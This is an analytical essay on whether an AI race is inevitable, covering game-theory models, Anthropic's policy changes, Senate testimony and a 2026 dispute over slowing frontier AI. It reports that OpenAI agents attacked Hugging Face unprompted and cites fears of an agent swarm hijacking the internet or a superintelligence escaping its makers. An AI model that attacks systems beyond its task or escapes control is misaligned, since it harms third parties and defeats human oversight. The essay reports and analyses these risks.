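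### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In the simplest model of an AI race, two governments each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other has decided. In this example, which uses invented scores, each government scores the outcome 4 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 0 if it holds back while the other races, and either 5 or 3 if it races alone.

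| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 5 or 3 | 2 |

If racing alone scores 5, a government does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other stops, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who say the two countries have no choice usually have something like it in mind.

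If racing alone scores 3, each government does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can run off and catch a hare. Let p be the probability that the other government holds back. Then:

- Holding back scores 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages 4p.
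- Racing scores 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, which averages 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2.

Holding back is better when 4p > p + 2, which means when p is above 2/3.

In a stag hunt, the belief that a race is inevitable is enough to cause one. Suppose both governments would prefer to hold back together, but each has heard so much about the coming race that it gives the other only a 50% chance of holding back. The average payoff is then 2 for holding back and 2.5 for racing, so both race and get 2 each. In a prisoner's dilemma the belief changes nothing, because both would race anyway. Seeing two countries race is therefore not enough to tell which game they are in.

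The difference between 5 and 3 may come down to how dangerous people think the technology is. Suppose having the only superintelligence is worth 6 if its owners control it and −9 if they lose control. If the chance of losing control is d, racing alone is worth 6(1 − d) − 9d, or 6 − 15d. That is 5 when d is about 7%, and 3 when d is 20%. The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma at about 13%, where racing alone is worth 4. Two officials who want the same things can therefore disagree about which game they are in. Restraint works only if both governments see the danger. If Beijing thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will race whatever Washington does, and Washington will race too if it knows this.

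Restraint is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma if the governments play it repeatedly. Each can threaten to race permanently if the other cheats once, so a government that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 every time. If a government values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, restraint is at least as good as cheating when 4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. But the threat won't deter a government that expects to win before anyone notices, because there would be no later rounds.

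### How careful will the racers be?

Governments and companies also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for any number of teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for its own safe AI, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e for a rival's safe AI, where e measures how much the teams dislike each other. At e = 1, a rival's safe AI is as bad for a team as a disaster.

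Suppose n teams all choose the same safety level s, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, where μ is the range of capability. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, where e is the level of hostility, so the team gains εse/μ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it loses ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or the teams choose full safety if that exceeds 1. More teams and more hostility therefore make everyone less careful, while a wider range of capability makes them more careful, because cutting safety then has less effect on who wins.

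Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the chance of disaster here because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind. Hostility also increases it. With five teams that know nothing about their own or each other's strength, halving hostility (e) cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

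Adding teams can make a race safer. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. The chance falls only when capability matters much more than risk-taking, which may not be true of AI.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), extends Armstrong and colleagues' model by allowing a disaster to be worse than a hated rival's victory, which matters for the argument between Washington and Beijing. The harm from a disaster, C, is measured relative to the value of winning safely. Each of two governments either races, with a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its work completely safe.

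For two equally capable governments that think the winner takes everything, and with little uncertainty about who would win, their formulas give roughly these results:

- If a catastrophe costs less than 1.6 times the value of winning, both race.
- If it costs between 1.6 and 8.9 times as much, they are in a stag hunt.
- If it costs more than 8.9 times as much, each pauses whatever the other does.

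8.9 is a very low number for anyone who thinks a catastrophe could mean human extinction. But restraint can still fail when one country is clearly ahead. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both are equally careful, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses whatever the other country does. The other country races, because racing against a careful leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to about 38%. People who say that China would exploit an American pause fear this outcome.

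Under the "pause" in this model, somebody still ends up with superintelligence, but safely, so it isn't a ban. The model also depends on what governments believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, citing researchers' warnings, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until someone could show it was safe. Most of their evidence comes from the United States and its allies, although China signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from AI.

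### Do the dangers turn the race into a stag hunt?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Supporters of a race believe both claims, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the claims make racing a terrible idea. If China expected an American project to leave it defenceless, it might attack the data centres before the project was finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to overthrow their own government.

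Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". In their example, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. (Their table matches their text only if the column player's score is listed first.) With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance of the other doing the same is greater than one in nine.

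The threshold is so low because racing alone scores only 2, a number that supporters of a race would dispute. A country without a rival close behind can take its time and may be much safer. Once the other side had stopped, the chances of war and of losing control could both fall, and the prize would still be there. Katzke and Futerman are right that a lone racer faces serious dangers, but their argument also requires those dangers to outweigh the prize.

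Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI*. They start from the prisoner's dilemma they think supporters of racing imagine, then change one score at a time.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
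| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They doubt that the winner would dominate, because a small lead may not be enough. A country at level 30 on some scale of AI capability could perhaps overpower one at level 15, but not one at level 29. A large lead would also be hard to keep. They report that experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, and that only the top level would keep out a determined superpower. A rival could therefore steal the leader's AI or, if that failed, sabotage the data centre.

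These are good points, but they don't produce a stag hunt by themselves. In the third row of the table, racing is as good as holding back if the other side holds back, and better if it doesn't, so a cautious government would still race. The stag hunt depends almost entirely on the last row, which lowers the threshold to 1/3 only because joint restraint now scores 5 for benefits such as shared safety research and less risk of war. Two governments that stopped but still suspected each other might not get those benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do warn readers to rely on the order of the scores and not their exact size.

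They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race no matter what. They think that no one can be certain of this and that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

### The case for keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made perhaps the best-known case for staying ahead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He thought the United States could use part of its lead for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment, when AI began to improve itself quickly, and then negotiate worldwide safety rules from a position of strength. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out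 that Alibaba was investing more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence.

Some supporters add that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. A method that works on today's AI may fail on a much more capable system, and nobody can find that out until that system exists. Better AI could also do some of the safety research itself.

The model in *Racing to the precipice* partly supports Aschenbrenner. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, so a leader with twice the lead is twice as careful (up to complete safety). A country that is far ahead can slow down without being overtaken. But the lead has to be big enough, and some estimates put China's best models only two or three months behind. If those estimates are right, the United States could slow down only briefly.

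A country in the lead would also have to be willing to give up some of that lead to make its AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, which is useless if its owners won't stop when it is. A government that had told its voters for years that it must win might find stopping very hard. Racing would also give researchers more advanced systems to study, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum calculate that if it doubles the speed of development, researchers get half as long with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

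Rendall and colleagues also question Aschenbrenner's assumption that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and would then either accept American rules or lose a war whose damage Americans could bear. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would make a dictatorship permanent, but they point out that an American monopoly on it could help an American dictator. They add that the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

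So a lead can improve safety, but only if it is long and the side that holds it knows when to use it and isn't attacked in the meantime. Aschenbrenner's argument would be much stronger if some government had said in advance how many months of its lead it would give up, and what test result would make it do so.

### How good do the inspectors have to be?

In a stag hunt, a government needs enough evidence to be confident that the other side is holding back, and this may take less than people think. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be holding back or cheating, and must be two-thirds sure that the rival is holding back before it will do the same. Its inspectors would catch a cheat 70% of the time and would never accuse an honest country. If they find nothing, the chance that the rival is holding back rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 77%, which is high enough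 for the government to hold back too. Inspectors who caught just over half of all cheats would be good enough. But if the government had started with only 20% confidence in its rival, they would need to catch more than 87.5%.

Katzke and Futerman make this point in general terms and conclude that verification of a treaty could be "far from perfect" and still work. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a government that knows its rival is holding back still prefers to race, so even perfect inspectors aren't enough and someone must also punish cheats. On the scores used earlier, a cheat gains 1 point, so if inspectors catch half of all cheats, the punishment must take away more than 2 points. Severe economic sanctions might be enough, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that few people have proposed concrete ways to enforce such a treaty.

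In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher kind of punishment that needs no treaty. Each great power should be ready to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction". It would make racing alone less attractive, but a government could easily misjudge activity in a data centre and fire missiles at it. Researchers would also keep finding ways to train the same AI with fewer chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether the plan would be better than a race.

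Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is keeping its promise may also see enough to help attack it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, think this is why arms control is rare. In later work with Tristan Volpe, Vaynman argued that the problem is worst for technologies that a country uses everywhere and whose military and civilian forms look alike. Ordinary AI fits both descriptions about as closely as any technology could. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is different, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and because no economy depends on it yet.

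That distinction was reasonable in 2024, but it may be hard to keep. A company would train superintelligence in the same kind of data centre, and by much the same methods, as its next commercial model. A treaty would therefore have to limit the size or abilities of ordinary models, which companies and armies do depend on. Katzke and Futerman also concede that verification would get harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or train with far less computing power.

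In *Racing to the precipice*, teams that know more about each other take more risks, but those teams have already decided to race, so the result doesn't show that inspections would do harm. Inspectors could also report whether a country is training anything above an agreed size without revealing how good its researchers are.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

People who work on a dangerous technology often say that refusing would be pointless, since someone else would take their place. The British philosopher Glover (1975) examined this excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) explains the paper with a standard example, a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that somebody else will take if you turn it down. Glover observed that most of us don't take the excuse very seriously in such cases, but he thought it very hard to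 refute, especially for people who judge actions mainly or entirely by their consequences.

He also saw that the argument is dangerous even when correct, because people would use bad versions of it to justify terrible behaviour. One solution he discussed, according to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), was to keep the idea secret, but it is much too late for that in the AI industry.

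Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, discussed the related problem of acts that do harm only when enough people perform them. In his example, a butcher orders chickens in batches of, say, 25. Most people who buy a chicken change nothing, but one in 25 triggers the next order, so on average each buyer is responsible for one chicken. A laboratory's decision to hurry may work similarly. Its rivals may keep to their schedules nine times out of ten and all bring their releases forward the tenth time.

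The claim that someone else will do it runs together three separate questions:

1. How likely is it that nobody else will do it at all?
2. If somebody does, how much later will it happen?
3. Will they do it better or worse?

In an invented example, a laboratory could build a powerful AI next year with a 10% chance of catastrophe. If it abstains, there is a 20% chance that nobody builds such a system and an 80% chance that a less careful rival builds it a year later. The rival's methods would carry a 15% risk today, but another year of safety research would cut that to 12%.

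| Effect of abstaining | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Perhaps nobody builds it | 0.2 × 10 = 2 points lower |
| The rival is less careful | 0.8 × (15 − 10) = 4 points higher |
| The rival builds it a year later | 0.8 × (15 − 12) = 2.4 points lower |
| **Total** | **0.4 points lower** |

If the laboratory abstains, the chance of catastrophe is 9.6% instead of 10%, so it should abstain, though only just. Small changes in the guesses can reverse the answer. If the chance that nobody else builds it is 5% instead of 20%, abstaining raises the danger to 11.4%. If the rival is just as careful as the laboratory, abstaining lowers it to 6.4%. (The sum leaves out everything good the AI might do, which would count against abstaining.)

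"Someone else will do it" is an answer to only the first of these questions. If a rival would certainly build the same thing at the same time and just as safely, then neither building nor abstaining would change the outcome, and the laboratory would need some other reason to go ahead. It usually claims to be more careful than its rivals. Every laboratory can believe this about itself, but they can't all be right. If each one builds because it thinks the others are reckless, the result is a race that all of them wish somebody would stop.

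The chance that nobody else acts isn't fixed either. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, but very few of those could pay for a frontier system. Quitting quietly probably changes nothing, but a laboratory may change a good deal by publicly offering to stop if three named competitors do the same, and it loses little if they refuse.

### Anthropic drops its promise

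Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is a real case of this argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, set out the safety measures the company would need before training or releasing more capable models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, removed that commitment.

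Anthropic argued that a company which paused while others went ahead could make the world less safe. In that case, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company also blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. One executive said it made no sense to make one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old trigger for pausing with a published safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders will review.

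Critics saw a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi reports that some outsiders now think no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything, and that many expect Anthropic to do nothing that would seriously interfere with its business. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

Anthropic has a fair case on the first two questions. If it had stopped alone in February 2026, OpenAI and Google would almost certainly have carried on, and the most advanced AI would have arrived only slightly later. Its argument therefore depends on the third question, whether it is more careful than its competitors. It may be, but it is judging itself and earns billions of dollars if the answer is yes. Risk reports that outsiders check would be better evidence than the company's word.

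The critics are right that the promise lost most of its value when the company dropped it. A promise to stop is useful to rivals, governments and the public mainly because it still applies when stopping hurts the company. Under version 3.0, Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. That makes sense for one company, and it is close to how the leader behaves in *Racing to the precipice*, where safety shrinks with the lead. But the promise therefore lapses when the race is close, which is when the model predicts the most danger. Anthropic also revised the policy four more times by July 8, so a rival could hardly plan around any one version.

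Anthropic still paused some of its riskier training that summer, so the change didn't mean that it would never stop. The change also didn't show that nobody could slow AI down. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down on its own without help from regulators, which is an argument for regulation. The old promise may have helped to bring about some of that regulation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that policies of this kind became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, and those laws also apply to Anthropic's competitors.

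## Who says that AI cannot be stopped, and to what end?

A company that says it can't slow down alone may add that a government could make all the companies slow down together. A government is more likely to try if its legislators think this could work. In 2023 and 2024, a US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI", and some witnesses told the senators that it was already too late to hold the technology back.

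### Genies and gold rushes

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the record of these hearings, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She listed the witnesses and their employers, then picked out passages of one to six lines and grouped them by theme to find ideas about AI that the participants shared. She took this approach partly from Langdon Winner. He described how a tomato-picking machine eliminated an estimated 32,000 farmworker jobs in California, and how people who believed that technology is always progress dismissed the machine's opponents as enemies of progress.

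Leach found that industry witnesses repeatedly made three claims that senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can avoid it, and that the American companies building it are promoting American values.

William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, put the second idea most plainly in September 2023, when he told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle" because anyone can read the algorithms and send the software anywhere in the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at an earlier hearing. Dally was right about software already released, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But a model that hasn't been trained yet can't have spread, and training one at the frontier takes many thousands of chips, which have to be physically shipped. Nvidia makes most of those chips, and the US government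 had restricted their export to China eleven months before Dally spoke, so his company had good reason to want senators to think of AI as software.

In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two of the three witnesses at a Senate subcommittee hearing that July, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed it. The third was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush, with no rules and very few people to enforce any.

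This forecast was correct, because the laboratories didn't pause. But it was an odd reason for a senator to give against trying, since he and his colleagues could change the lack of rules.

Leach goes further and says that neither Blumenthal nor Sam Altman would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power. That seems unfair to both of them. Altman proposed at the first hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a plan for a licensing body. Congress didn't pass it, but Blumenthal evidently thought something could be done. Altman also told the senators that OpenAI could release its systems step by step, so that people had time to adjust, or build a very powerful one in secret and release it all at once. Leach is more convincing when he points out that Altman didn't mention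 the option of not building it.

The study also has limits as evidence. Leach quotes examples of each idea but doesn't count how many witnesses or senators expressed it, so her paper doesn't show how common it was. She also says that ten of sixteen participants represented industry, which doesn't match her total of 21 witnesses. One of the most deterministic images she quotes came from Russell, who had signed the letter asking for a pause. He put the cash value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, which Leach calculates is about 222 times the value of the whole American stock market, and called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward".

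Leach sees a contradiction in the industry's case, because its witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that a strict law would stall it. Both claims could be true if AI is unstoppable worldwide but the American lead in it is easy to lose. A strict American law would then only help China. Some witnesses argued along these lines. Dally wanted Congress to weigh national security and abuse of the technology against "preserving the U.S. lead", and Rijul Gupta, head of the start-up DeepMedia, warned the senators not to copy China's "state-driven" rules.

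### What people have used the race for

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a journalist's article in Transformer, traces the idea of an AI race in American policy. It draws on *When the chips are down*, a longer paper she wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, including Transformer's editor. She dates American fears of losing an AI race to China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI. Soon afterwards, a sponsored article in The Atlantic by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS warned of a contest at least as important as the space race.

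Americans had earlier worried about losing an AI race to Japan. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that is highly critical of the AI industry, says this fear helped launch the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. DARPA later abandoned the programme, which cost about a billion dollars.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used the race with China to argue for lighter regulation. In April 2018 he had to explain to the Senate how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He told the senators that if they restricted American innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", though he accepted that companies should ask for special consent before using facial recognition. Two years earlier, as Transformer points out, he had been courting the Chinese government, and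 had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square during that period.

Defence companies used the same warning to argue for military spending. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Transformer reports contracts of up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale. The warnings did not necessarily win these contracts, since Scale got its deal in 2022 and Wang testified in July 2023.

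The race has also justified subsidies and export controls. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, asked for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on the export of chipmaking machines. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had prepared the way for these restrictions in a speech that autumn linking advanced computing with national security.

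Transformer attributes these controls partly to the belief that whichever country reached AGI first would dominate permanently. This belief probably explains the later controls better than the first ones, because by Transformer's account, senior officials became much more worried about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the first controls.

On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, Wang bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". The ad linked to a letter whose five-point plan included more public investment in AI and more government use of it, both good for Scale's business. Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI. His AI Action Plan, published that July as "Winning the Race", directed agencies to remove rules that slowed AI and speed up permits for data centres. It also kept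 controls on the most advanced chips, but Phenomenal World (2025) describes the administration's new priority as selling the "American AI technology stack", meaning chips, data storage and models, around the world.

Democrats and Republicans have both used this language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025, where the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman, who had proposed licences two years earlier, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

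| Who invoked the race | When | What it was meant to support |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | 2018 | Lighter regulation of facial recognition and similar technology |
| Palantir and Scale AI | From about 2019 | A larger military AI budget and contracts |
| National Security Commission on AI | 2021 | Subsidy, military spending and export controls |
| Biden administration | From 2022 | Export controls |
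| Scale AI's advertisement | January 2025 | Public investment and government use of AI |
| Trump's AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Lighter regulation, faster building and sales abroad |

"Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. The table supports her, since it includes policies that conflict with each other. Biden's officials barred sales of advanced chips to China so that America would win, and Trump's officials have agreed to allow some sales while also promising to win. Rendall and colleagues take the permission to sell Nvidia's H200 as a sign that the American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing. But officials may agree that there is a race and disagree about how to win it. Either way, a legislator who is told there is a race still needs a reason to think it calls for the proposed policy.

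In a text entered into the record of the House of Representatives, the AI Now Institute (2025) found that the loudest early promoters of the "arms race" came from the technology industry and the defence establishment. The institute has also called the arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it brings them support from the US government and perhaps others.

Anthropic has used the race mostly to argue for export controls. Its May 2026 policy paper describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, America has tightened its controls and disrupted Chinese "distillation" (training a model on the answers of a better one), and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, America has "chosen not to act", and Chinese firms have caught up or gone ahead. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, made a similar case to a Senate committee on Anthropic's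 behalf. Chhabra (2025) testified that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power, and lagged meaningfully only in computing power.

Both texts treat the race as inevitable but its winner as undecided. Most race framing makes both assumptions, because America wouldn't have to win a race it could stay out of, and no policy would help it win if the winner were already certain.

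### The September dispute

On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Four days later, Amodei published an essay in which he asked the whole industry to slow down.

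Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that was no better behaved could take over "the entire internet" through a network of hijacked computers. He proposes three steps, which needn't come strictly in order:

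1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
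3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and they can verify the results.

Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. He compares safety research on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and says today's models can teach researchers a great deal. That is a fair point about research, but governments could have used the time to work on laws. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei himself complaining that "passing laws can take time". If Congress had started on a law in 2023, it might have had one ready by 2026.

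Amodei's view of what people can choose changed during 2026, or at least his emphasis did. In January, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". By September, he held that companies and governments could decide the speed of that passage. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ..." and by the societies that govern it. He proposed legislation including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but he also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

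He supports that phrase with three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and people can build it safely. All three are reasons not to want to stop. The first could also be a reason why stopping is infeasible, if he means that China would carry on regardless. But that is a forecast about the Chinese government, and he wants Washington to negotiate with that government. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he must think that at least one company is able to stop.

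The first essay was much less conciliatory towards China than its third step suggests. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes the CEO's warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He wanted America to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines. He expected America to widen its lead significantly over the next three to five years if it did this well.

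Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman also promised to admit embedded evaluators, and that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal too.

On September 14 Trump called the efforts to get his administration to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America. The next day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress couldn't impose a moratorium without losing the country's edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Amodei had asked for government support where the law made it hard for companies to coordinate, not for a moratorium, and Johnson's answer, as reported, didn't address that request. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump and praised his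 instincts in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interest. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a longer article in the same newspaper that also includes Johnson's remarks, quotes Chinese experts who thought that Amodei and the politicians both wanted to keep America ahead and disagreed only about the method. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that slowing down would never become real policy, because companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

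The experts had a point about Amodei, who does want America to stay ahead. Another analyst, Xiang Ligang, found it contradictory to ask China for cooperation while trying to slow its progress, according to *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. It isn't strictly a contradiction, as the American and Soviet missile treaties showed. But a Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should agree to slow down while America uses the time to pull further ahead. Ma's prediction was less accurate. Within days, OpenAI began its second pause of the year, though a short one.

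| | Treated as fixed | Treated as open |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Somebody will build very powerful AI | How fast, how safely, and which country leads |
| Altman | Nothing, in his short reply | The pace |
| Trump | There is a contest, and the winner takes the prize | Who wins |
| Johnson | China will gain if America stops | How companies regulate themselves |
| Experts in Global Times | America wants to hold China back, and companies won't slow down | Whether the major economies cooperate |

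None of the Americans in this exchange who brought up China treated its conduct as something American restraint might change. Amodei came closest with his third step. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't also slow down.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". In Bauschard's view, Amodei would need to explain which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He would also need to explain how a slightly better model leads to military domination when factories, energy, engineers and allies also matter. Bauschard adds that if AI becomes so powerful that none of those things matter, the United States may not be able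 to control it either.

### Does everyone think the future is settled?

Some scholars see determinism on every side of the debate. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen speaks for the accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics who care most about the harm AI already does, such as surveillance and racial bias. The paper examines what future each text describes, whose values it puts first, where it places AI in the history of technology, and how much power over the result it attributes to people.

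They write that each of the three narratives "presents the technology's trajectory as predetermined", and that this leaves governments to choose between extremes. Safety advocates push for central control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critics think reform is futile.

Their own evidence doesn't fit this well. They report that DAIR does not imagine AI as inevitable and wants people to be able to refuse harmful systems. They also report that MIRI wants an international halt or strict limits, and some kind of "off switch", which would be pointless if nobody could stop AI. MIRI very confidently predicts that if people build a superintelligence whose goals differ from ours, it will disempower or kill us, but whether they build it remains open. Andreessen sounds the most like a determinist, yet he treats regulation and pessimism as enemies, and he would have no reason to fight them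 if they couldn't slow anything down.

Bareis and Katzenbach found better evidence of a shared belief in 2022, when they compared policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. The governments described different futures, but each said that uncertainty about the future made its own leadership necessary.

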